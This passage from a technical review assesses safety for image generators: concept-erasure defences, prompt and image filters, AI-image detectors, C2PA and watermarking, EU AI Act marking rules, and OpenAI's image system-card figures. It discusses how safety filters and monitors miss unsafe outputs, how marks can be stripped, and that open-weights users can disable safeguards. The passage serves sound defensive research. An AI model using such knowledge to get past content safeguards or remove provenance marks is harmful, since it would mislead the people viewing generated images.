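| SPEED | 67.0% | 36.4% | 79.9% | 51.1% | 21.81 | 29.75 |
| *Fine-tuning* | | | | | | |
| SafetyDPO | 46.0% | 18.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 15.82 | 30.00 |
| MACE | 19.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 15.3% | 36.52 | 25.08 |
| TRCE | 3.2% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% | 12.11 | 30.48 |

SLD reduced violent content far more than sexual content. The figure for sexual content slightly understates SLD's effect, because a prompt counts as successful if at least one of its two pictures is risky. If the two pictures were independent, SLD reduced the share of sexual pictures from about 85% to about 65%, which is still a poor result.

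After UCE's edit to remove sexual content, 61.8% of the sexual prompts still worked, even though nobody had written them to get around UCE. RECE, which adds adversarial training to a similar edit, lowered this to 39.9%, but its output matched ordinary prompts less well.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger protection usually means worse pictures. MACE fits this pattern, with the lowest rates in three of the four categories and by far the most damage. TRCE is an exception, with the lowest sexual rate and the least damage of all nine, though it was worse than SLD at preventing pictures of illegal activities. Several people worked on both T2I-RiskyPrompt and TRCE, so an independent test of TRCE would be useful.

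Copyrighted characters were harder to remove. Without a defence, 82.6% of prompts for these characters succeeded. SPEED raised the rate slightly, to 85.4%, and most of the other defences left it above 50%, but TRCE reduced it to 15.7%. Characters may be harder to remove because they have little in common visually, so a method has to remove many separate concepts at once. For political figures, MACE cut the rate from 91.4% to 0.5%, and TRCE cut it to 5.9%. RECE and SafetyDPO failed during training in both tests and left no usable model.

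ESD isn't among the nine defences. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old generator with a small CLIP text encoder, so the same defences might perform differently on a generator with a large language model in front of it.

### Damage that the usual scores miss

FID and the CLIP score may understate how much a defence degrades a generator's output. FID compares the overall statistics of two collections of pictures, and a CLIP score can stay high even when a picture contains the right objects in the wrong number or colour. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, therefore used TIFA to re-examine several defences that retrain the text encoder and leave the denoising network unchanged.

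One of these, DES, seemed to do almost no damage to the model's output by the usual measures. Its FID was better than the original model's, at 16.23 compared with 17.23, and its CLIP score fell only from 26.5 to 25.5. But its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, and its accuracy on prompts about food dropped by 13%. AdvUnlearn's TIFA score was 63.1.

Yousaf and colleagues attribute the loss to a change in the encoder's vectors. They measure how spread out the vectors of $B$ harmless prompts are:

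$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert z_i - \bar{z} \rVert^2$$

where $z_i$ is the vector of one prompt and $\bar{z}$ is the average. If "two golden retrievers" and "three golden retrievers" have nearly the same vector, the generator can't tell how many dogs to draw. DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value and AdvUnlearn to 72%. Within DES, the spread shrank most for food prompts, to 68%, and the categories that shrank more also tended to lose more accuracy.

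This is a correlation, but the researchers also tested the idea by adding terms to DES's training that preserve the spread and keep similar prompts close together. The TIFA score recovered to 75.4, and the average attack success rate was 1.2%, compared with 67.6% for the original model. Strong protection therefore need not greatly reduce comprehension.

Yousaf and colleagues found that SafeCLIP, the safety-trained encoder in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, also compresses its vectors and loses accuracy on detailed prompts. This strengthens the suspicion that its lower rate of unsafe output is partly due to weaker comprehension of prompts.

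A defence in the text encoder protects a backbone-driven system only if the system still uses that encoder. GILL replaces the encoder's output with vectors from its projector, so its generator would receive nothing directly from a safety-trained encoder. But the encoder could still influence the projector during training, because the distance loss would teach the projector to imitate the encoder's milder version of a violent caption. A projector trained with the denoising loss alone, as in MetaQuery, wouldn't learn this. Changes to the denoising network, such as ESD's, remain in place with either kind of training, although ESD trains on the text encoder's vectors, so the edited network might respond less reliably to a projector's.

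### Filters on prompts and finished pictures

Filters don't change the models. A service can update the filters whenever its policy changes, and a mistake in a filter doesn't damage the pictures it lets through. Zhang and colleagues tested four filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, separately and together. The table gives the average success rate over all 14 categories and the rates for three of them.

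| Filter | What it checks | All categories | Explicit sexual | Bloody | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% | 97.6% | 67.6% | 73.7% |
| Keyword list | Words of the prompt | 11.9% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| NSFW text classifier | Meaning of the prompt | 17.0% | 1.3% | 26.1% | 62.7% |
| NSFW image classifier | Picture | 66.2% | 17.2% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| Q16 | Picture | 51.0% | 83.4% | 18.0% | 72.0% |
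| All four | Prompt and picture | 8.9% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 2.3% |

Zhang and colleagues infer that risks are easier to recognise in a prompt than in a picture. However, their test favours prompt filters, because its prompts are unusually clear and the researchers compiled the keyword list specifically for the test's categories. They also tested the image classifiers on logos and cartoon characters, which the classifiers' developers never meant them to detect. The NSFW classifier did fairly well on its own subject, sexual content, as did Q16 on bloody or frightening content.

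The test also doesn't measure how often the filters block harmless requests, because every prompt in it is risky. A keyword list is especially likely to block requests for medical, historical and news pictures that share words with harmful requests. The generator defences have rough damage scores but the filters have no equivalent, so T2I-RiskyPrompt can't show whether a filter or a change to the generator is the better trade-off.

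### Filters that read the conditioning

A filter can also check the vectors that guide the generator. Latent Guard adds a small network to the generator's text encoder. This network maps the encoder's outputs for a prompt and for each entry on a list of forbidden concepts into a common space. The system blocks any prompt that lies close enough to an entry. A developer can change the list without retraining the network, and a prompt can match an entry without containing the same word.

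*InGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a newer system with a similar first step. A classifier reads the text encoder's vectors and labels each prompt unsafe, risky or harmless. The system blocks unsafe prompts and shifts the vectors of risky ones towards safe content before passing them to the generator. The classifier can be small because the text encoder, often a large language model in current generators, has already interpreted the prompt.

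A third component checks the picture partway through denoising. In an ordinary diffusion model, a noisy latent is a known mixture of the clean latent $z_0$ and noise:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the share of the original signal, in terms of variance, that remains at step $t$. Replacing $\epsilon$ with the generator's estimate and solving for $z_0$ gives a preview of the finished latent:

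$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

If the detector finds something harmful in the preview, the system stops and saves at least half of the denoising steps.

Alibaba's team tested the system on five generators, including Qwen-Image-2512 and a unified model, InternVL-U. The team reports safety rates of 97.9% to 98.8%, at least as good as ordinary filters on the prompt and finished picture, and 57.5% to 73.5% less disturbance to harmless requests. Some harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, such as one for a round blue robot animal that resembles the cartoon character Doraemon but isn't him.

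The baseline safety rate is well above zero, because without any safeguard the sexual prompts produced flagged pictures 30.5% of the time on FLUX.2-klein and 76.9% on HunyuanImage-2.1. The team also built the test prompts with the same procedure as the training prompts, though from different source images, which probably makes them easier for the classifier than requests from elsewhere. Still, the results support the idea that vectors people can't read contain enough information to separate harmful from harmless requests.

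Such a classifier might also work on the vectors that GILL's projector makes from signal tokens, because the distance loss pulls them towards the text encoder's vectors and the generator can use both. But a small distance doesn't guarantee the same classification. Suppose the text encoder gives a harmless caption the vector $(0.8,\ 0.2)$, and the classifier flags any vector whose second number is above 0.3. Projector outputs of $(0.8,\ 0.45)$ and $(0.8,\ -0.05)$ are both at a squared distance of 0.0625 from the caption's vector, so the distance loss penalises them equally, but the classifier flags only the first.

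There is even less reason to expect the approach to work in systems trained with the denoising loss alone, because that loss does not pull their vectors towards the text encoder's. There appears to be no published test of it on either kind of system. *InGuard* comes closest because it includes a unified model, but its classifier is designed for a generator's own text-encoder vectors. A first test with GILL would take little work. Researchers could encode the same harmful and harmless captions with the text encoder and with the backbone and projector, then compare the classifier's results on the two sets of vectors.

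### Open weights and overlapping failures

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who runs the model can turn off its filters. They can also turn off InGuard, because it leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Safeguards inside the weights are harder to remove, which is the main argument for ESD and similar methods, though further training can still remove them. Users of a hosted service never have access to the weights, so this argument matters much less there, and a filter's lower risk of damaging harmless pictures matters more.

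A service can also combine safeguards, as OpenAI does with checks before and after generation, but adding layers helps less than it would if the safeguards failed independently. In T2I-RiskyPrompt, the keyword list let through about 15% of the prompts that would otherwise have succeeded, the text classifier 22%, the NSFW image classifier 84% and Q16 65%. If these failures were independent, all four together would let through less than 2% of those prompts, and the overall success rate would be about 1.4% instead of the actual 8.9%.

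Averaging over categories that vary in difficulty explains part of the difference, but a gap remains within single categories. For miscellaneous disturbing content, independent failures would give a rate of about 7%, while the measured rate was 26.2%. Some prompts evidently get past several filters at once. A prompt filter and a backbone could also miss the same prompts, since both have to recognise the harm from the wording. A monitor that checks only the finished image should make different mistakes, provided its developers trained it on that kind of harm.

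## Recognising and marking generated images

A realistic picture of a flooded high street breaks no ordinary content policy. An output monitor that checks for blood, nudity or hateful symbols will let it through, but the picture can start a panic if someone posts it as a photograph of a real town. The harm depends on what viewers believe, and a service can't predict how someone will later caption the picture.

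OpenAI acknowledges that, without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people, places or events. Its filters can stop some of these, such as a picture of a named politician in handcuffs, but people need a way to recognise the others after they leave the service. They can use detectors, which look for traces that generators leave by accident, or marks, which are signals that a service adds on purpose.

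### Detectors do worse on unified models

Leng and colleagues, who found that the unified models they tested produced more unsafe images than Stable Diffusion, also tested whether detectors could recognise images from the same seven models as generated. They took 2,000 harmless captions, half from MSCOCO and half from Flickr30k, two collections of captioned photographs. Each model generated one image per caption, 14,000 in all. Two commercial detectors, Winston.AI and Illuminarty, and two open ones, DE-FAKE and AIorNot-SigLIP2, labelled every image real or fake.

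The detectors generally detected a smaller share of the images from the unified models. The gap was widest for AIorNot-SigLIP2 on the MSCOCO captions, where it detected more than 81% of the images from each Stable Diffusion model but only 60.0% of VILA-U's and 47.8% of Janus's. DE-FAKE did well on every model, with slightly lower rates for the unified ones.

All 14,000 pictures were fake, so a detector that labelled every picture fake would have scored 100%. The rates allow a fair comparison of models under the same detector. A newsroom can't use them to decide which detector to buy, because it also needs to know how often each one labels genuine photographs as fake.

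### Retraining closes the gap, but only for familiar models

Leng and colleagues suspected that the problem was the detectors' training pictures, which came mostly from diffusion models. They continued training both open detectors on 1,400 real photographs and 1,400 generated pictures, 200 from each model. Accuracy on the unified models rose by up to 20%. When they trained the detectors from scratch on 42,000 pictures, half of them real, DE-FAKE exceeded 90% on every model, and AIorNot-SigLIP2 showed a similar trend. Detectors can evidently learn to recognise pictures from these unified models, but outsiders can't retrain the commercial detectors, so their users have to wait for the companies to do it.

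A detector in use will also be given images from models that didn't exist when its developers trained it. To simulate this, the researchers trained DE-FAKE on real photographs and on generated images from Janus only. It became nearly perfect at recognising Janus's images but did poorly on those from the other unified models and from Stable Diffusion. Training the existing detector further worked better than training one from scratch, presumably because it kept some of what it had already learned.

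Leng and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the variety of designs among unified models. That is plausible, since Janus decodes a grid of codebook tokens and Bagel removes noise, and the two processes probably leave different traces. But Janus was the only model they used as a single source of training images. Without the same experiment on a diffusion model, we can't tell whether training on a unified model's images leads to unusually poor transfer.

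### Longer descriptions, fewer detections

Prompt length produced the most interesting result for systems with a backbone. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 MSCOCO captions with the original photographs and had it write a fuller description of each scene, then repeated the step to get a still more detailed version. All seven models generated pictures from all three versions, and the DE-FAKE detector, which the researchers had trained from scratch, was then run on the pictures. The table converts their accuracies into the share of pictures the detector missed.

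| Model | Missed, original captions | Missed, most detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| TokenFlow | 6.6% | 20.1% |
| VILA-U | 1.8% | 12.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | about 0.3% | about 0.3% |

Most of the change came with the first expansion. Leng and colleagues conclude that unified models interpret the extra detail and use it to generate more realistic pictures, while diffusion models can't.

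A backbone that follows detailed prompts closely could well have this effect. If a prompt describes a river scene with mist, out-of-focus reeds in the foreground and low sun from the left, a model that follows all of it has to draw many of the details of a real photograph, whereas a model that misses half of it fills the gaps with its own recurring patterns, which a detector can learn. The comprehension that helps a unified model carry out a complicated harmful request would then also make its harmless images harder to tell from photographs.

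The experiment doesn't establish this. GPT-4o had seen the real photographs, so its descriptions may have made the generated pictures more like the images the detector had learned to classify as real. The detector was also trained only on pictures made from short captions, so pictures made from long descriptions may have differed from its training data in the same way as pictures from a new model. Training it on some of them might restore most of the lost accuracy. Turbo's steady rate could mean that it didn't use the detail, or that it leaves a trace too strong for any amount of detail to hide.

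No one asked people whether the pictures looked real. The results cover only detection software, which at its worst in this test still caught about 80% of TokenFlow's pictures. But the effect might not require any effort from the user, because a prompt enhancer like Qwen-Image-2.0's could add the detail automatically.

### Signed metadata

A service can use a mark to declare that it generated a picture, so nobody has to guess, as a detector does. A program can add the mark once the picture is finished, so marking doesn't depend on how the backbone connects to the generator.

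C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The program first computes a hash of the picture's data $x$, a short string of characters that changes completely if any of the data change. It writes a record $m$ that states, for instance, which tool made the picture and that the tool was an AI system. Then it signs the record and the hash together with a secret key $k$ that belongs to the service:

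$$h = H(x), \qquad s = \text{Sign}_k(m, h)$$

The file contains the record, hash and signature. A program that reads them uses the service's public certificate to check that $s$ matches $m$ and $h$, and recomputes the hash to check that the picture has not changed since the service signed it. If someone without the secret key alters the record or moves it to another picture, one of these checks fails.

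The signature proves who made the statement, but not that the statement is true. Forging a record is very hard, but deleting one is easy because the picture displays just as well without it.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, is part of the picture itself. Modern systems usually use one neural network trained to add a faint pattern and another trained to find it, but a much simpler textbook scheme shows why a program can easily read a pattern that nobody can see.

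Give each of the $n$ pixels a secret value $w_i$, chosen at random as $+1$ or $-1$. To mark the picture, change the brightness $x_i$ of each pixel, measured from the picture's average, by a tiny amount $\alpha$ in the direction of $w_i$. To read the mark, multiply every pixel by its secret value and take the average:

$$x'_i = x_i + \alpha w_i, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x'_i$$

The positive and negative terms nearly cancel in an unmarked picture, so $c$ is close to zero, while in a marked picture it is close to $\alpha$. The random error in $c$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical variation in brightness.

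For a 512 by 512 picture, $\sqrt{n}$ is 512. If $\sigma$ is 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the standard error of $c$ is about 0.1. A change of one brightness level, $\alpha = 1$, is invisible, yet it puts $c$ about ten standard errors above zero. If the reader reports a watermark only when $c$ is more than five standard errors above zero, it will wrongly flag about three in ten million unmarked pictures.

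If a website compresses the picture and the pattern loses half its strength, $c$ falls to about the threshold, and the reader misses nearly half of such pictures. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the picture never carried the mark, although a positive result is strong evidence that it does. Cropping or resizing also shifts the pixels relative to the secret values, so a practical reader has to find the alignment again or use a pattern that tolerates the shift.

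### What survives sharing

The next table sets out what to expect from the two designs. It is an argument from design, with no measured rates behind it.

| What happens to the picture | C2PA record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file unchanged | Stays | Stays |
| A website re-encodes it and drops the metadata | Gone | Weaker, but probably readable |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Gone, because the screenshot is a new file | Probably readable, unless the picture is much smaller or heavily cropped |
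| Someone sets out to remove the mark | Gone in seconds | Takes more skill, and may damage the picture |

Metadata and watermarks fail in different circumstances, so a service gains by using both. OpenAI reports that it adds C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark to Images 2.5 pictures from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. It says the watermark makes provenance more resilient, but that there is no single solution. The system card has no figures for how often either mark survives an upload or a screenshot.

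Outsiders could easily measure how often watermarks survive ordinary sharing. A tester could post marked pictures to the main social networks, download them again and count how many still carry the mark, then repeat the test with screenshots and crops. Deliberate removal needs separate tests, because a watermark that survives compression may still be lost when someone runs the picture through another image generator.

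### The duties in EU law

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to visibly label deepfakes and unreviewed AI-written text on matters of public interest.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the transparency obligation covers a picture that a reasonable viewer might take for something real, but not one that defies the laws of nature. This test presumably applies only to the visible label, since the second paragraph sets no such condition for the machine-readable mark. If so, a picture of a dragon over Brussels would need the mark but not the label.

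Both duties apply from 2 August 2026. However, an adopted amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) gives providers whose systems were on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The extension doesn't cover the deployers' labelling duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The Act leaves open how to mark a picture. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026, fills in the method. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, summarises the technical measures:

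- Providers add digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC considers it the only technology that fits the description of the metadata. Keeping a log or fingerprint of each output is optional.
- They keep existing marks, as far as is feasible, when a user uploads a marked picture for editing, and their terms of use forbid people to strip marks.
- They offer the public a free way to check whether a picture came from their system.
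- By 2 February 2027, they make their detectors work together, so that nobody has to try every company's detector in turn, as fact-checkers do now.

The Act requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, and IPTC believes no current technique is all four. The law firm Slaughter and May similarly says double marking is needed because no single technique is enough to comply. Freshfields, another law firm, notes an exception that allows a single layer of marking for AI inside a closed physical product.

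The code is voluntary. The Commission found it adequate on 8 July 2026 and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, 103 of them for the providers' section. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX. Alibaba, ByteDance and Stability AI, the companies behind Qwen-Image, Bagel and Stable Diffusion, are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show the authorities by other means that they comply.

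Under the amending regulation, codes of this kind have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies, although the Commission calls this code a "legally certain pathway" to compliance. A signatory can expect regulators to look mainly at whether it keeps to the code, but a court could still find its marks inadequate.

### What a mark can't show

An unmarked picture may be a photograph, a generated picture that lost its marks, or a generated picture that never had any. Someone who runs an open model privately can usually skip the step that adds the marks, just as they can leave out a filter. The duty to label doesn't apply to them either if their use is personal and non-professional, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes such use. A hoaxer at home with an open model may therefore produce a picture without a mark or a label, and no check for marks will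 expose it. If people get used to seeing labels on generated pictures, they may trust an unlabelled one more.

A missing mark doesn't show that a photograph is fake. Most cameras and phones in use don't sign their pictures, so the lack of a C2PA record doesn't support a politician's claim that a real photograph is AI-generated.

Marks also address only deception. A sexual image of a real person humiliates them whether or not it is marked, and viewers who know it is fake can still use it to harass or blackmail them. EU law therefore covers such images under separate bans. A watermark could help investigators trace an image to the service that made it, but only after it has been made.

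## What developers report about their own image systems

A developer can test a complete image service with its filters running and see which part stopped each request. OpenAI has published such tests for several versions of ChatGPT's image generator. In the most detailed one, a version with a backbone that reasons before drawing produced unsafe pictures less than a third as often as the standard version. But the filters missed a larger share of those unsafe pictures, so the share of all pictures that were unsafe and got past the filters hardly changed.

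### From the request to the finished picture

The checks date from March 2025, when OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) presents the new generator as part of GPT-4o itself. OpenAI (2025) explained that the older DALL·E was a diffusion model, whereas GPT-4o's generator was autoregressive. An autoregressive generator produces a picture piece by piece, as Janus Pro does.

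In OpenAI's Images 2.5, a language model first decides whether to refuse a request, a decision that safety classifiers made in Images 2.0. If the request is not refused, it goes to an input monitor, then the generator, then an output monitor. Both monitors are the same model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI also lists a check that analyzes uploaded pictures and prompts together, meant to catch malicious edits. Lee and colleagues' composition cases, in which two harmless pictures combine into a harmful one, need this kind of check. OpenAI doesn't report separately how well this check works. Its published results put requests that include pictures in the same category as religious satire and several other subjects.

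### Images 2.0 in standard and thinking mode

OpenAI tested Images 2.0, released in April 2026, with 3,112 prompts it had designed to produce policy violations. It collected the finished pictures and measured which filters would have caught the unsafe ones. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the picture broke the policy.

OpenAI ran the test in standard mode and in thinking mode, in which the backbone reasons about the request and can search the web before generating a picture. Thinking mode produced so few unsafe pictures on the first run that OpenAI repeated the prompts to measure recall better. The table sorts the unsafe pictures by the filter that caught them. Some of the counts are differences between OpenAI's published totals.

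| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both filters | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the picture filter | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt filter | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The filters together caught 658 unsafe pictures in standard mode and 406 in thinking mode, so recall fell from 96.1% to 87.5%. They missed 27 unsafe pictures in standard mode and 58 in thinking mode, or 0.87% and 0.84% of all pictures in each mode. Reasoning cut the share of pictures that were unsafe by a factor of 3.3, but the filters missed 3.2 times as large a share of the unsafe ones, so the overall share of missed unsafe pictures barely changed. If recall had stayed at 96.1%, the filters would have missed only about 18 unsafe pictures in thinking mode.

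So few unsafe pictures got past the filters that the final rates are uncertain. If every picture is treated as independent, the true rate in thinking mode could be anywhere from about 40% lower to 50% higher than in standard mode. The range is somewhat wider than that because prompts were repeated. The test therefore can't rule out that thinking mode moderately lowers or raises the rate once the filters are on.

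The reduction before filtering is much too large to be chance. OpenAI attributes it to safe-completion training, which taught the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones before drawing. This is good evidence that a backbone can make a generator's output safer. But ChatGPT also has a language model in standard mode, so the result doesn't compare a generator with and without a backbone. OpenAI also didn't report how often thinking mode changed harmless requests that only looked suspicious.

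The benefit would be easier to see in a system with weaker filters. Without the picture filter, unsafe pictures that got through would have made up 5.0% of all pictures in standard mode and 3.5% in thinking mode. Without either filter, the rates would have been 22.0% and 6.7%. A backbone like this one would therefore still hold back someone who runs an open model without its filters, as long as they kept the backbone.

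### Why the filters missed more in thinking mode

One possible reason is that the remaining cases were harder. If the backbone softens blunt requests for gore, the unsafe pictures that remain come mostly from ambiguous requests, which a filter is likely to miss. OpenAI doesn't offer this explanation, but its figures are consistent with it. The prompt filter's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, while the picture filter's fell only from 87.3% to 76.9%. Both modes used the same prompts. If the prompt filter checked the text the user typed, its recall could have fallen this far only because the unsafe pictures came from a different subset of those prompts, whose wording was harder to recognise as harmful.

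The prompt filter may instead have read a prompt that the backbone had rewritten. The rewriting could then have made some harmful requests look milder without making the picture safe. OpenAI could settle the question by running the filter on both the original and rewritten prompts for the same pictures.

Grader errors could also explain part of the fall. Judging each picture ten times removes random mistakes, but not a misreading of the policy that the grader repeats every time. If the grader wrongly labels one safe picture in 200 as unsafe, and the filters correctly let all of these through, about 12 of the 685 violations in standard mode would be false. In thinking mode, about 32 of the 464 would be false, because that mode produced many more safe pictures. Without these errors, the combined recall would be 97.8% in standard mode and 94.0% in thinking mode, a gap less than half the published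 one. The prompt filter's recall would still fall from about 79% to 51%, so grader errors are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

The two filters also complement each other well. In standard mode, 27 unsafe pictures escaped both, compared with about 20 if the filters had failed independently. In thinking mode, 58 escaped, compared with 56. Inspecting the finished picture evidently catches many things that aren't apparent from the prompt. In T2I-RiskyPrompt, by contrast, four filters together let through several times as much as they would have if they had failed independently.

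### Small differences in Images 2.5

In September 2026, OpenAI tested two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts as a baseline.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Both new models produced safe pictures slightly more often than Images 2.0, and those differences are statistically significant. There were no statistically significant differences in unsafe pictures shown, either overall or in any category.

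OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which is meant for two systems that receive the same prompts. The test ignores every prompt on which both systems had the same result. Let $b$ be the number of prompts where only the old model showed an unsafe picture, and $c$ the number where only the new one did. If the models were equally safe, each of these prompts would be as likely to count against one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven is then

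$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

For sexual requests, Sunburst's rate was 0.52% and the old model's was 2.07%, which looks like a large improvement. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but all its percentages for this category fit 193, which would make these rates one prompt and four prompts. If the failures were on different prompts, $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and

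$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 5}{32} = 0.375$$

A difference this large would therefore arise by chance more than a third of the time.

The overall percentages are consistent with 34 unsafe pictures for Sunburst and 51 for Images 2.0 out of 3,112 prompts, the same number of prompts as in the April test. With those counts, the difference would have been significant if about ten or more prompts had produced unsafe pictures from both models. The difference was not significant, so most prompts that produced an unsafe picture from one model must not have done so from the other. Differences between the models could be part of the reason, but chance probably plays a role too, because the same prompt gives a different picture each time. A user who repeats a failed request may therefore get an unsafe picture on another try.

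### Sexual and political requests

The categories reach similar final rates in very different ways. The table gives Sunburst's results for five of the nine categories, and the last column shows the old model's rate of unsafe pictures.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
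| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |

The system blocked nearly nine in ten sexual requests, while nine in ten political requests produced a picture that the grader considered safe. These results do not establish that, without the filters, the generator would readily draw sexual content and rarely draw harmful political content.

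The results don't support that conclusion, because "blocked" covers several different events. OpenAI labels the column as unsafe generation, but defines it as cases where the safeguards blocked the prompt and the user saw no picture. If the system refused a request before it reached the generator, nobody knows what the generator would have produced. With the filters off, the share of sexual requests that produced an unsafe picture could in principle be anywhere from 0.52%, if every blocked request would have led to a harmless picture, to 89.6%, if every one would have led to an unsafe picture.

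The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range. In the April test, OpenAI counted unsafe pictures before filtering, and Images 2.0 in standard mode drew one for 22.0% of the prompts. In the September test, the blocked and unsafe shares for Images 2.0 add up to 24.7%. The similarity suggests that most blocks stopped an unsafe picture, though this comparison uses overall averages and the pattern could be different for sexual requests.

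A "safe picture" result is also ambiguous. The backbone may have turned a request for a fabricated riot into a peaceful march, the generator may have misunderstood the request, or the original prompt may not have been very provocative. Measuring how closely each picture followed the prompt would help to separate these cases.

The wrongdoing category had the highest rate of unsafe pictures shown. If every block was correct, the safeguards caught about 78% of unsafe results in this category, compared with more than 99% for sexual content. Unlike nudity, which is visible in the picture itself, a forged receipt or a diagram for a break-in can look like an ordinary document. The estimate for wrongdoing is rough because it probably rests on about seven missed prompts.

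### The same model with two different scores

In the card for Images 2.5, Sunburst showed or would have shown unsafe pictures for 1.09% of prompts, compared with 1.64% for its predecessor, Images 2.0, on the same test. The difference was not significant. Images 2.0's own card gave its rate as 0.87%, so comparing the headline figures of the two cards would make Sunburst look less safe than Images 2.0.

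OpenAI doesn't explain the change in the old model's score. It may have replaced some prompts, revised the policy, or used a stricter grader. The filters around the old model may also have changed between April and September. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because 1.64% of 3,112 prompts is 51 unsafe pictures, nearly twice the 27 in the first test. Any of the other explanations would make it impossible to compare totals from different cards.

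The September results also don't separate standard mode from thinking mode. All three models produced safe pictures for 75% to 79% of the prompts, much closer to April's figure for standard mode (78%) than for thinking mode (93%). OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have repeated its most useful comparison for Images 2.5.

Images 2.6 replaced Images 2.5 on 4 November 2026 and can also make short GIF animations, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026). Arab48's *ChatGPT gets new tools for creating and editing animated images* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests on 3,077 prompts, the rate of unsafe, unblocked output was 1.72% for the new Sunburst and 2.14% for the new Flare. Both rates are higher than the 1.09% and 1.41% in the 2.5 card, but OpenAI found no significant overall difference between the new models and the old ones. The old models therefore probably scored worse on the new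 test than they had in September, as Images 2.0 did before them.

These figures for still pictures may not cover violations that arise from movement, which can occur in both animations and video. OpenAI applied stricter limits to some GIFs than to still pictures and acknowledged that it still finds harmful motion hard to detect.

### Pictures that contain dangerous instructions

An image generator that can write legible text and has some scientific knowledge can put instructions in a picture. A chatbot might refuse to explain in text how to make a toxin, then generate an infographic that explains it. Older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 posed little of this risk because they could hardly write a readable sentence. This is a clear case where a more capable backbone could make a system riskier, because the danger comes from better comprehension.

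OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts for pictures that might help a novice make dangerous substances, including biological toxins. An expert in biological weapons reviewed the results and found that a limited number were accurate enough to possibly help a novice. OpenAI therefore treated the model as if it had reached the "High" level for biological risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

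OpenAI wrote a version of its biological-risk policy for pictures and had the safety reasoning model apply it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. It tested this monitor on 772 pictures in the risk category and reported recall and precision comparable to those of its text safeguards, but gave neither figure. OpenAI also uses reasoning models and human reviewers to review conversations afterwards, and sometimes suspends the accounts of people who repeatedly try to violate the policy. This later review can detect patterns across many requests, which the live monitor checks one at a time.

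For Images 2.5, OpenAI gave the image models the questions it uses to test language models on biology and cybersecurity. The models had to draw a picture containing their reasoning and a final answer, and only the answer counted towards the score. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the High level in either field, but OpenAI kept the precautions it had introduced for Images 2.0.

Keeping them seems sensible, because the later result doesn't show that the danger went away. Drawing an answer is harder than typing it, so a model that could type the right answer may still garble the lettering or run out of room for its reasoning when it draws. Someone who wants a harmful infographic could also do the research elsewhere and ask the generator only to lay it out. The expert review of Images 2.0 was closer to that use, since it assessed the practical value of finished pictures. But it relied on one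 expert's judgment, and OpenAI doesn't report how many pictures the expert saw.

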